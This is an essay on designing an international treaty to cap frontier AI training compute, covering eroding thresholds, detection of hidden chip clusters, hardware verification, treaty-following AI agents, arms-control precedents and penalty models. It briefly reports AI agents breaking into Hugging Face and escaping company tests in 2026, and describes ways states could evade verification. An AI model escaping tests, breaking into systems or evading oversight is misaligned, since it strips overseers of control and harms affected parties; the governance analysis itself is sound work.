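The draft's widest rule bars exports to non-members of all chips made with 28-nanometre technology or better, unless the technical body authorises the sale. This includes the processors in phones and laptops. The rule would give non-members a strong reason to join, but it would also burden billions of people whose devices have nothing to do with frontier AI. A treaty could exempt these products and still monitor AI chips, which inspectors can identify by their large high-bandwidth memory and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices.

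Controlling the supply chain does little about chips that buyers already own. New chips will eventually outnumber the old ones, but the risk of a secret training run depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the world total. Barnett considers widespread dispersal of AI hardware effectively irreversible, so each year that members delay registering chips leaves a larger stock to find.

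### How fast a fixed limit loses its force

Better algorithms and data keep reducing the training compute developers need to reach a given capability. If the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years a fixed compute limit will allow models that would originally have needed gᵗ times the limit. After five years, that multiple is 3⁵, or 243, if the compute needed falls threefold each year, and 6⁵, or 7,776, if it falls sixfold.

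The last column of the table applies this to a model that needs 100 times the permitted compute when the treaty begins. Under the MIRI limit, that would be a model trained with 10^26 FLOP.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Factor lost in five years | Years until the model fits under the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 32 | 6.6 |
| 3-fold | 243 | 4.2 |
| 6-fold | 7,776 | 2.6 |
| 10-fold | 100,000 | 2.0 |
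| 20-fold | 3.2 million | 1.5 |
| 60-fold | 778 million | 1.1 |

Published estimates cover this whole range. Scher and colleagues use the threefold figure, which Ho and colleagues derived in 2024 from models dating from 2012 to 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives two- to sixfold, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites a newer estimate of about sixfold. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a survey of the evidence by a writer at the research group Epoch AI, gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between twofold and fiftyfold.

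The highest figures come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which tracks how the least compute needed to reach each of several benchmark scores fell across models from 2023 to 2025. The median fall is 16-fold per year, and the weighted average is almost 60-fold. For the following year, the paper forecasts a fall of about 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

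These results are fragile. The rates for individual score levels range from about twofold to 30,000-fold a year, and some depend on only two or three models. Readers objected that newer models may have prepared for the benchmarks, and that reasoning models need less training compute partly because they use more compute when they answer. The author accepted that nobody should be confident in any one number, but replied that most of the rates were well above threefold. Dropping two models that a critic suspected of distorting the result left the median unchanged and lowered the average to 44-fold.

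This "catch-up" rate is the relevant one for a treaty designer because it measures how soon others can cheaply reproduce a capability that somebody has already demonstrated. It might not continue under a ban, because some of the savings come from distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. A ban would stop the supply of better large models to copy, though developers could still learn from the existing ones.

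A ban might also slow the discovery of better methods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that two innovations could account for most of the gains between 2017 and 2023, and that both save more compute as models get larger. One is the transformer, the design behind modern language models. According to Epoch AI, its advantage over an older design was 6.3-fold in training runs of 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. If most progress depends on scale in this way, much of it came from larger training runs, and a cap on their size would cut off that source of progress. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out that researchers also need compute for their experiments.

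Relying on this would be risky. The experiments on scale stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and the conclusions for modern models extrapolate over another five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI also observes that capabilities had recently improved without much growth in training compute, probably because of better data. A treaty should therefore plan for at least a threefold yearly loss and have a procedure ready for a much faster one. A single discovery can also use up the margin without warning. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of progress at the usual rate.

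The limit on small clusters would erode in the same way. With threefold progress each year, a limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to about five after one year, two after two years, and less than one chip after three to give the same protection. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try. This erosion is probably the strongest argument for restricting some research, since the alternative is to search ever smaller premises.

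### Who may change the numbers, and how fast

A treaty that needs fresh ratification for every change could not update its limits fast enough. If a limit became three times weaker each year and an amendment took three years to negotiate and ratify, the old limit would be 27 times weaker by the time the new one took effect.

In the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body could immediately change the training limits, the cluster limit or the boundaries of restricted research if delay would endanger security. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it. This is quick, but either the United States or China could let an emergency reduction lapse by refusing to agree, perhaps because one of its companies had a large project under way.

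*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a parallel version on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book about superintelligence, handles this differently. Its 15-member council consists of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten members that the other parties help elect. After 24 hours of trying for consensus, a majority of those voting could make the same thirty-day emergency changes lasting, so no single state could block a reduction. But the United States and China could be outvoted on rules that mostly bind their own companies, and they would have to accept that possibility before joining.

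The European Union has already delegated this power, though its member states already shared institutions. Its AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, which triggers extra duties for the developer. The European Commission can update that figure without the full approval of Parliament, according to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025). Governments would probably want more say over a threshold that stops projects, because changing it is more contentious than changing one that only adds duties.

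States could also agree on a broad treaty first and add detailed protocols later, an approach called a framework convention. Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, think this may be the most practical form for a general AI treaty, but warn that many framework conventions have been ineffective. They recommend including firm obligations from the start on matters where states already agree. For compute limits, states could agree at the outset on what to count and who may revise the limits, and put the limits in an annex.

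A designer could also reverse the effect of the veto by writing a yearly reduction in the thresholds into the treaty, which would apply unless the council agreed to suspend it. The rules would then get stricter during a deadlock instead of weaker. Lower thresholds can keep the rules effective for several years, but eventually they would cover ordinary computing. A threefold yearly cut, for example, would bring the 10^24 FLOP ban down to about 4 × 10^21 FLOP after five years, a scale that 16 H100s can reach in three days and that the draft currently leaves unregulated.

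### When a model gains ability after training

Even a limit that kept pace with training methods would miss abilities that come from how people use a model. Developers can let it reason for longer, sample many answers and pick the best, or give it tools and a memory. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes a hypothetical capability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answered in a single pass, but only 10^24 if it could compute more when answering. The model trained with 10^24 FLOP would just fit under the MIRI ban.

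Existing rules have the same gap. Ansari finds that none of the EU's threshold, the now revoked American reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP and Britain's voluntary code covers computation at the time of use. Fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model with further training, is another weak point. It typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). The MIRI draft counts fine-tuning, but its separate limit of 10^23 FLOP would still allow a great deal of it.

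The AI researcher Sara Hooker goes further and argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for fixed thresholds to reduce risk. Ansari's milder conclusion, that training compute is a useful first filter but cannot be the whole regime, seems right for a treaty. Inspectors can check compute before a model exists, while capability tests, as *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* points out, miss dangers nobody has thought to test for. Rivals may also benefit more from a crude measure they can both verify than from an accurate one they would dispute.

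*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests counting computation at the time of use in any measure of a model's performance. This is harder than counting training computation because use continues after a training run ends. Total compute is also a poor measure of danger, since a popular translation service might use far more than a small group designing a weapon. A more workable rule might cover the largest amounts of computation that a service lets a model use on a single task, although a user could get around it by splitting up the task.

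Barnett argues that a model that becomes dangerous only with very heavy computation may need a large cluster that the regime already monitors, but this does not help with a model that is dangerous on a few chips. Scher and colleagues allowed existing models to keep running because, in August 2025, those models did not obviously seem able to help much in creating superintelligence. Much more capable models have appeared since, so negotiators would have to retest that assumption before exempting every model that exists when a treaty starts.

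If some of those models failed the test, the treaty would need limits on use as well. Ansari reviewed twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict use and found that commercial technology already exists for fifteen of them. They work best when the company cooperates and the user has modest skill. None was adequate against a highly capable state running the model itself.

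## Detect violations before they pay off

Breakout time is how long a government takes to acquire the forbidden capability after deciding to violate the regime's rules. Detection protects the other members only if they can notice the violation and respond in less time than that.

The length of a secret training run is the easiest part of breakout time to calculate. It is the total number of operations the run requires, divided by the number of chips and by the speed of each chip. An H100 has a top speed of about 10^15 operations a second in a number format common in training, and a well-managed project might achieve 40% of that, or 4 × 10^14.

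| Hidden chips | Run of 10^24 FLOP | Run of 10^25 FLOP | Run of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 50 years | 495 years |
| 100 | 289 days | 8 years | 79 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 289 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 289 days |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

Suppose members take up to 90 days to notice a secret run and another 60 to agree on a response and carry it out. A state with 10,000 hidden chips needs 289 days for a run of 10^26 FLOP, so members could stop it before it finished. With 100,000 chips, the run takes 29 days and could finish before members noticed it. The MIRI draft sets a limit of 10^24 FLOP, which even 10,000 chips would reach in three days. No government could notice and respond that quickly, so members would have to find the chips before the run began.

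Better training methods shorten these times. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, the 289 days become 96 after one year and 32 after two. Faster, low-precision arithmetic has a similar effect, which is why the earlier estimate for 16 chips was two years rather than five.

But a violator may also have to buy chips, build a site and test the finished model, which gives the other members more time. A state that hid a stockpile before joining would already have done much of this, so the first count of chips matters a great deal.

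### Finding chips that nobody has declared

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposals for verifying AI agreements. They divide the work into tracking new chips, finding existing undeclared chips, and making sure that monitored chips do nothing forbidden. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as limits get lower, yet the proposals focus most on chips already being monitored.

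Each government would first declare its chips and data centres, and the others would check the declaration against chipmakers' sales records. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, such a census could cover most chips fairly easily, because a few multinational companies hold the great majority and already keep records for export controls. But a government can press its own companies to falsify those records, so a census could not rule out a secret government site.

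Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI used public information to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to particular companies. They think investigators could trace all but roughly a million of the rest. A million chips as fast as the H100 could perform 10^26 FLOP in three days. One state is unlikely to have collected all the untraced chips, but their total is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

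The buildings that house AI chips are harder to find than the chips' owners. Epoch AI had located the buildings for only 15% of the chips, although it looked only for large sites. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents is usually recognisable in satellite images because it draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks odd on such a small building. In one test, image-recognition software found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 H100-equivalents fit inside a 12-metre container. Electricity records are little help at that scale, since millions of ordinary businesses use as much power.

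These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a state tries to hide one, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the larger ones would be difficult to conceal. Their figure of 10,000 for visible sites comes from a single study of public information, and intelligence agencies may do better. Agencies can also look for front companies, or for AI researchers who suddenly change their habits. Intelligence agencies have identified undeclared nuclear sites for the IAEA. But other governments can find it hard to check such findings, because sharing the evidence may reveal how the agencies got it.

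Distributed training makes the search even harder, because many small sites could work together as one large one. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory over searching for secret buildings. They warn that inspectors might have to monitor sites with 5,000 chips or fewer.

A register must also stay accurate when chips move. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes how a chip can show roughly where it is by answering a signal from a trusted server. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 km of the server. The method reveals only a general location, which makes it one of the least intrusive checks. The chip identifies itself with a secret key, and the method's main weakness is that anyone who extracted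 the key could make another device answer in the chip's place.

In March 2026, the US House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require location verification for exported AI chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes software checks of this kind as feasible in the near term, but hardware versions with strong tamper protection still need research.

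### Checking what known chips are doing

An inspector can count chips and install cameras without learning what the chips are computing. "Compute accounting" addresses this by tracking chip time. A data centre reports its jobs, the verifiers confirm as many as they can, and the operator tries to show that the unconfirmed time is too short for a forbidden run.

The accounting has to be very precise if the limit is low. At a site with 100,000 chips, leaving 1% of chip time unexplained is equivalent to leaving 1,000 chips unexplained full-time. Over a year, that is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 13% of a 10^26 FLOP limit but 13 times a 10^24 FLOP limit.

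*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes ways to check a data centre's reports. Power meters can show how hard the machines are working, and network taps can copy the data passing between chips for analysts to compare with the declared job. Verifiers can also rerun a sample of the declared work on other computers and see whether the results match.

Repeating the work requires the model, data and code, which companies and armies badly want to keep secret. One solution is a small computing centre that both sides have inspected and from which neither can remove the other's data. Baker and colleagues list building such a centre as an unsolved task, along with detecting code written to fool the check.

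Scher and Thiergart suggest a less intrusive method of restricting the flow of data in and out of small groups of chips. The chips in a group of 128, for example, could exchange data quickly with each other but have only a slow connection to the outside. The connection would be fast enough to send users a model's answers but too slow for efficient training with other groups. Inspectors would need physical access to check the wiring but would not need to see any code.

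Other methods rely on the chip itself. H100s already count their own operations, and designers could adapt those counters for a treaty. A more ambitious design puts an AI chip and a second, supervising processor inside a tamper-proof case. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, on-chip mechanisms are at an early stage and have no working prototypes. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version of the supervising processor in under two years, and then fit it to existing chips.

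Members would also have to trust the factories that make these devices. *International Security Applications* suggests taking apart a random one in every thousand finished devices. If a factory had compromised 1,000 devices, the chance of finding at least one would be 63%. The chance would be nearly 100% for 10,000 compromised devices, but only 1% for ten. Random checks are therefore good at catching the large-scale tampering needed for a secret training run, but poor at protecting a model's weights, since one compromised device might be enough to leak them.

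| Method | What it could detect | Secrets it could expose | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations and chip registers | Missing chips and false totals | Who owns how much computing power, including armed forces | Usable now, if companies open their records |
| National intelligence | Large hidden sites and covert projects | Whatever the agencies obtain, and their sources if they publish it | In use, but unreliable for small sites |
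| On-site inspectors | Undeclared chips and removals | Layout and equipment of the site | Usable now, if states allow access |
| Power and network measurement | Work that does not match the declared job | Activity patterns, and possibly data | Research stage |
| Re-running declared work | False reports about training | Models, data and code, unless a trusted centre protects them | Research stage |
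| Location checks | Chips that have left their declared area | Approximate location | Software versions near-term |
| Chips that measure or restrict use | Forbidden training | Little, if the design is sound | No working prototypes |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Any violation that staff know about | Trade and military secrets | Usable now, with uncertain results |

Several of these methods need only access, not new technology. Scher and Thiergart note that physical inspection can often replace technical tools that do not exist yet. Where inspectors cannot tell what a cluster is doing, the operator can switch it off and let them confirm that it stays off. This is reliable but also stops legitimate work, so the main benefit of better tools would be to let more of that work continue.

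Governments might refuse such access to computers that handle secrets. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) assumes that militaries and intelligence agencies will use the same kinds of chips as everyone else, and that small sites could train models together. Under these pessimistic assumptions, the researchers judged that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing but could after five years of serious effort. They expected detailed rules on AI-enabled weapons to remain hard to verify even then.

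### What staff can reveal

A secret project has to keep its own employees quiet. If each of 200 people had a 1% chance per year of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report in a year would be 87%. With 20 people it would be 18%. The 1% is only an illustration, and in a police state it might be far lower. Baker and colleagues caution that relying on insiders' reports depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are. Such reports will also become less likely if AI systems take over research work, because a secret project will then need fewer people.

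Interviews work even if nobody comes forward, because inspectors can compare the stories of different employees. They also help check bans on research, which may require little hardware. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 mechanisms for verifying such bans, some of them for uncovering secret projects. To protect legitimate secrets, Baker and colleagues would limit whistleblowers to a narrow set of subjects and keep their reports out of public view.

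Baker and colleagues group all these methods into six layers: chip features, network taps, power and similar sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Any one of them might in principle verify compliance by itself. Even mediocre layers can be effective in combination. If each independently had only a 30% chance of catching a violation in time, at least one of the six would catch it 88% of the time.

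That result holds only if the layers fail independently. A government that controls a hidden site, its workers and its power supply could defeat several layers at once, and meters at declared sites would not detect the hidden one. In mid-2025, Baker and colleagues also expected that a determined state could get around the chip-based and sensor-based layers until much more research was done. That left intelligence and personnel as the most usable layers, but nobody knows how well they would work.

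### Chips that report and chips that enforce

If the supervising processors can be built, treaty designers will have to choose whether they report how a chip is used, leaving governments to respond, or block forbidden work themselves. Blocking seems safer because a government could not abandon the rules overnight. The chips would accept new rules only with the cryptographic signatures of all or most members, so a state that wanted to escape the rules would have to manufacture unrestricted chips or bypass the restrictions.

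*International Security Applications* nevertheless finds that reporting is probably more stable than enforcement, because a state gains a head start if it secretly learns to unlock enforcing chips before its rivals can.

In the game-theoretic model from the discussion of cheating, whether defecting beats complying can depend on the size of the defector's head start. The model assumes that complying is worth 1, that victory is worth 1.5, and that a race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. If reporting chips limit the first defector's chance of winning to 60%, defection is worth 0.81, less than complying. If a secret way to bypass enforcing chips raises that chance to 90%, defection is worth 1.22. The 60% and 90% are only illustrations, since nobody knows how large either head start would be.

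The model also suggests that fast detection alone cannot deter every government. Between evenly matched rivals, a defector caught at once still has about a 50% chance of winning the race that follows. With the same risk of catastrophe, defecting is then worthwhile for a government that values victory more than about 2.2 times as much as the agreement. To deter such a government, the regime would also need penalties.

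There are still reasons to prefer enforcement. When an agreement based on reporting collapses, every member immediately has a large stock of unrestricted chips, which could start a very fast and dangerous race. Enforcement is also better if even brief cheating could give the violator a decisive advantage or cause a disaster. The model also simplifies by treating losing the race as no better than a catastrophe, so it probably understates how attractive defection would be in practice.

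The two approaches can be combined. Chips could block a small class of especially dangerous training runs and report on the rest. They could also require a licence that expires, so that if a government hid a shipment of chips and claimed to have lost it, the chips would eventually stop working. However, whoever issued the licences could abuse the power to shut down other people's computers.

### Treaty-following AI

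A more speculative proposal would build compliance into AI systems themselves. *Treaty-Following AI* describes AI agents that carry out tasks with little supervision and obey their government unless an order would breach a particular treaty. The treaty might forbid attacks on critical infrastructure or runaway automated AI research. If such agents did much of a state's work, other states could have some confidence in its behaviour without watching every action.

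The idea has some precedent, since developers already train models to follow a written "constitution" or specification. An agent that refused to help with a forbidden training run could also make cheating harder, especially if AI systems did much of the research. Scher and Thiergart discuss a similar idea and think it is probably feasible for the systems of late 2024 after a few years of research. They think it could be extremely difficult for much more capable systems, because it resembles the general problem of making AI do what people intend.

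The proposal covers only agents that states deploy, and leaves private ones for later. It is also conditional on being "technically and legally feasible". Members would have to agree on how an agent should interpret an ambiguous treaty, perhaps through a special tribunal. A state would also have to prove that it was running the treaty-following version and had no other agents, which would again require monitoring its computers. Developers cannot yet reliably keep agents within simpler limits, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 showed. For now, treaty-following AI could at most supplement the other methods.

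### What nuclear inspectors can and cannot find

The IAEA has a long-established version of the breakout test. Its safeguards glossary defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make a nuclear explosive, which is 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The glossary also estimates that a state would need 7 to 10 days to make metal parts for a weapon from plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal, 1 to 3 months from spent reactor fuel, and 3 to 12 months from low-enriched uranium.

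*Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* cites the principle that detection time should roughly match conversion time. The traditional inspection goals do not quite meet it, calling for detection within one month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium. A state that had prepared everything else could turn plutonium metal into weapon parts about three weeks before inspectors were due to detect it, and any response would take further time. The regime has accepted this gap for decades, partly because the conversion estimates assume a state that has already built and tested everything else it needs.

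Iraq exposed a much larger gap. IAEA inspectors checked whether its declared nuclear material was still there, but had little authority to look for anything else. Iraq, a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, allowed these inspections while it secretly worked on enriching uranium. Inspectors learned the extent of the programme only after the 1991 Gulf War, even though some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a site they visited regularly.

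In response, the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol in 1997. States can choose whether to accept it. Those that do must report more of their nuclear activities and let inspectors visit more locations at short notice, often 24 hours, and take environmental samples. According to the IAEA, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force in June 2025, and 144 of them also had an Additional Protocol.

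Even with these powers, inspectors need years to conclude that a state is hiding nothing. According to an EU statement to the IAEA's board, the agency has reached that conclusion for 75 states and is still evaluating 63 others that have accepted the protocol. For most of the rest, it can draw conclusions only about declared material, or none at all. These gaps remain even though the IAEA (2025) reported more than 3,000 inspections at over 1,300 facilities in 2024.

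An AI regime would face the same division between declared and undeclared activity. Nuclear work leaves particles that inspectors can collect with a cloth, but a finished training run may leave no comparable trace. No fixed amount of compute can serve as the equivalent of 8 kg of plutonium either, because the compute needed for a dangerous model keeps falling. However, there are far fewer AI chip factories than uranium mines, so inspectors could start with a more complete count of chips than of uranium.

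### Inspections nobody requests and violations nobody looks for

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, gives its members a stronger power than the Additional Protocol does. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The accused state can still shield secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, and three-quarters of the convention's Executive Council can block a request that they consider abusive.

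In the convention's first quarter-century, no member used this power. By July 2023, inspectors had verified the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes, through routine inspections. No member requested a challenge inspection even when investigators concluded that Syria had used chemical weapons after joining in 2013.

Governments probably avoid requesting inspections because an accusation damages relations, invites one in return, and can backfire if inspectors find nothing. An AI treaty could reduce this problem by making some short-notice inspections automatic or random, so that no government has to accuse another. The right to request a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention may still deter some cheats, but there is very little evidence of this because no government has used it.

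The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped create the treaty and then expanded a secret weapons programme that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected the cause, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Outsiders began to understand the scale of the programme when the scientist Vladimir Pasechnik defected in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992.

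This history should lower expectations about whistleblowers. Thousands of people knew of the programme, yet well over a decade passed before one of them gave outsiders a detailed account. Negotiators later tried to add verification to the convention, but the effort collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. The United States objected partly because inspections would expose commercial and defence secrets without reliably catching cheats. Governments will probably raise the same objection to data centre inspections.

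Detection worked better for CFC-11, a gas that damages the ozone layer. Under the Montreal Protocol, countries had to end almost all production by 2010. In 2018, a team led by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that annual emissions had risen by some 13,000 tonnes since about 2012. The following year, another team used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace about 7,000 tonnes of the increase to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces. China acted against illegal producers, and by 2019 emissions had fallen sharply.

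The scientists could detect the gas without permission to enter a factory because it drifted across borders. Even so, it took about six years to notice the violation and another year to find the main source. That delay was tolerable because the damage to the ozone layer built up slowly and the violators gained little beyond cheaper foam. An AI regime would have nothing in the atmosphere to measure, and six years is far longer than most of the breakout times in the table above.

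### How close detection has come to watertight

The answer depends on the limit that members choose. Suppose they want any secret run to take at least a year, so that they have time to find it and respond. At the chip speed used earlier, enforcing a limit of 10^24 FLOP would require them to find every hidden cluster of about 80 chips or more. That threshold rises to 8,000 chips for a limit of 10^26 and 80,000 for 10^27. The strict limits in the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare run from 10^24 to 10^27, so the lowest would require members to find clusters a thousand times smaller than the highest would.

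Sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly visible, but smaller ones often are not. Current methods can therefore detect violations of a 10^27 FLOP limit unless a state hides its site very well. A limit of 10^26 is borderline. Satellites fall far short of what a limit of 10^24 would require, so the MIRI draft would depend instead on an almost complete register of chips and on whistleblowers. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, then about two years from now 8,000 chips will be able to do what takes 80,000 today, and the higher limits will also become harder to enforce.

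Detection is therefore good enough to make a large secret project risky, but it can miss violations, especially those involving small clusters, chips that disappeared before the regime began, or stolen models. Research could make small clusters easier to detect, and an early census of chips would leave fewer unaccounted for when the regime begins. Neither would help once someone has stolen a model's weights.

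## Set consequences that deter cheating without deterring membership

Technical work on verification often defers the question of how members should respond to a violation. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, for example, assumes that members can deter whatever they can detect. Whether that is true depends partly on why states break treaties, which scholars have debated since the 1990s.

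### Why states keep or break their promises

Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that states keep most of their treaties and that most violations are not deliberate. They blamed ambiguous wording, the time that social and economic change takes, and governments that lack the money, staff or authority to do what they promised. Penalties do little to help a government that wants to comply but can't. They are also expensive, and states rarely impose them. Chayes and Chayes recommended openness about each party's record, help in settling disputes over the text, and technical and financial aid.

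George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that compliance may look good only because most treaties require little. Governments tend to sign agreements that require roughly what they would have done anyway. Nobody gains much by breaking such an agreement, so it needs no enforcement. A "deeper" treaty, which moves states further from what they would do on their own, makes cheating more profitable, so the threatened punishment has to be larger. High compliance with shallow treaties is therefore weak evidence that a deep one could work without penalties.

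A ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP would be very deep, because it would stop the main business of some of the world's most valuable companies, and a government that secretly continued might hope for a decisive lead. Downs and his colleagues are the better guide to that case. But an AI treaty would also produce many breaches of the kind Chayes and Chayes describe. Parties would disagree about how to count operations or whether a line of research is restricted, and some governments would struggle to control their own officials. During China's campaign against air pollution between 2013 and 2017, local governments protected their industries by under-reporting emissions and disabling monitors, until Beijing sent its own inspectors. A province might protect its AI company in the same way. The agents that escaped from American companies' tests in 2026 could have put the United States in breach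 of a treaty without anyone deciding to cheat.

### How penalties affect the decision to join

A small model connects the decision to comply with the decision to join. Suppose membership gives a state a benefit b and imposes a burden c. Secret cheating would bring a further gain g. The other members punish a cheater with probability p, and by mistake or in bad faith they punish an innocent member with probability f. Punishment leaves a state worse off by s. A state that stays out gets u, its outside option.

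An honest member can expect b − c − fs, while a cheat can expect b − c + g − ps. A member complies if g is at most (p − f)s, and a state joins if b − c − fs is at least u. Raising the penalty s makes cheating less attractive but membership riskier for honest states, because any of them could be punished by mistake. In the table, b − c is 6 and g is 12.

| Chance of punishment for a cheat (p) | Chance of punishment for an innocent member (f) | Smallest penalty that deters cheating | Value of joining for an honest state |
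|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 25 | 5.5 |
| 10% | 2% | 150 | 3 |
| 10% | 5% | 240 | −6 |

If staying out is worth nothing, a state joins in the first two cases and refuses in the third. If staying out is worth 4, it joins only in the first. Better detection deters cheating and makes membership safer at the same time, which heavier penalties cannot do.

The compliance condition sets a minimum for the penalty, g/(p − f), and the joining condition sets a maximum, (b − c − u)/f. Some penalty satisfies both only if p/f is at least 1 + g/(b − c − u). With the numbers above and an outside option of zero, a cheat must be at least three times as likely to be punished as an innocent member. In the bottom row, a cheat is only twice as likely to be punished, so no penalty would work. If cheating were worth 60 instead of 12, the ratio would have to be at least 11. For a government that places almost unlimited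 value on winning in AI, no realistic ratio is high enough.

Large penalties may also be impossible to enforce. Suppose the 6 is a yearly benefit and the penalty is exclusion from the regime. A penalty of 25 then means excluding a member for a little over four years, which the others might manage. A penalty of 150 means 25 years, and few governments would believe that the others would shut out a major economy for that long.

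The p in the model is also lower than the chance of getting caught, because members don't always punish the cheating they find. If inspectors catch half of all cheats but members punish only one in five of those caught, p is 10%, and the necessary penalty rises from 25 to 150. Governments also have good reason to take f seriously. In 2003 the United States led an invasion of Iraq over stocks of banned weapons that Iraq no longer had.

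### A ladder of responses

Members can protect the innocent by responding in steps and saving heavy penalties until the evidence is strong. In the bottom row of the table, members carry out an inspection before imposing any penalty, and it confirms 90% of true violations and clears 80% of wrongly accused members. The chance of punishment falls from 10% to 9% for a cheat and from 5% to 1% for an innocent member. The penalty needed to deter cheating drops from 240 to 150, and the value of joining rises from −6 to 4.5. States might therefore join a regime they would otherwise have rejected, although the inspection takes time, which a cheat can use.

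*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the MIRI draft, proposes short deadlines for investigating suspected violations. A member that suspected another would notify that state and the Executive Council. The suspected state would have 36 hours to acknowledge the message and five days to explain itself, half the ten days that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the explanation did not satisfy the accuser, the accuser could request a challenge inspection. Once the council called for one, the suspected state would have 24 hours to open the site. In the meantime, officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it.

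If the council decided immediately, inspectors could enter a site in about six days. A run of 10^25 FLOP on 10,000 hidden chips would take 29 days, so inspectors could interrupt it, but a run of 10^24 FLOP would take three days and finish before they arrived. Each member would face at most 20 challenge inspections a year. The cap would prevent harassment, but it would also allow a state that had scattered its chips over 100 small sites to keep most of them from being inspected that year.

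After finding a violation, the council could require more monitoring or restrictions, make the violator give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions, which include sabotage and military strikes. Suspending privileges, such as chip deliveries or a vote on the council, would add a clearer step between monitoring and sanctions. Members can withdraw and restore privileges quickly, so a mistaken suspension would harm an innocent state less than a bombing or years of sanctions. The severity of a suspension depends on how much the state benefits from membership.

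The lower steps suit the violations that Chayes and Chayes describe. A government that has miscounted its chips can correct the figure, and one that cannot control a company can accept help. A government that refuses to do either gives the others some evidence that it is cheating deliberately.

### Consensus and the problem of judging oneself

The MIRI draft would let the Executive Council order a challenge inspection or find a violation only by consensus. The United States and China could therefore each block inspections of their own sites and findings against themselves. If we consider only the council's own procedures, p in the model would be close to zero for these two states, which are the most able to build the forbidden systems.

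Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by having both countries run their own verification programmes, with access to everything the regime's technical body learns. If China blocked an inspection, the United States would know and could respond on its own. But smaller members would depend on one of the two to act for them. An AI treaty could instead copy the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters vote to stop it, and require consensus only for the most severe penalties.

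### What a majority could do to Syria

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. From 2014 its forces attacked towns with chlorine, and in April 2017 they used sarin again, at Khan Shaykhun. A joint team from the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the convention, blamed the Syrian government for several of these attacks. Russia, Syria's ally, then used its veto in the Security Council to end the team's mandate.

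The convention's members could get around the veto because they can decide by a two-thirds majority. In June 2018 they voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW identify the perpetrators itself. In April 2021 they voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's rights to vote and hold office in the OPCW. The suspension came about seven years after the first chlorine attacks and was a very small punishment for using chemical weapons on civilians.

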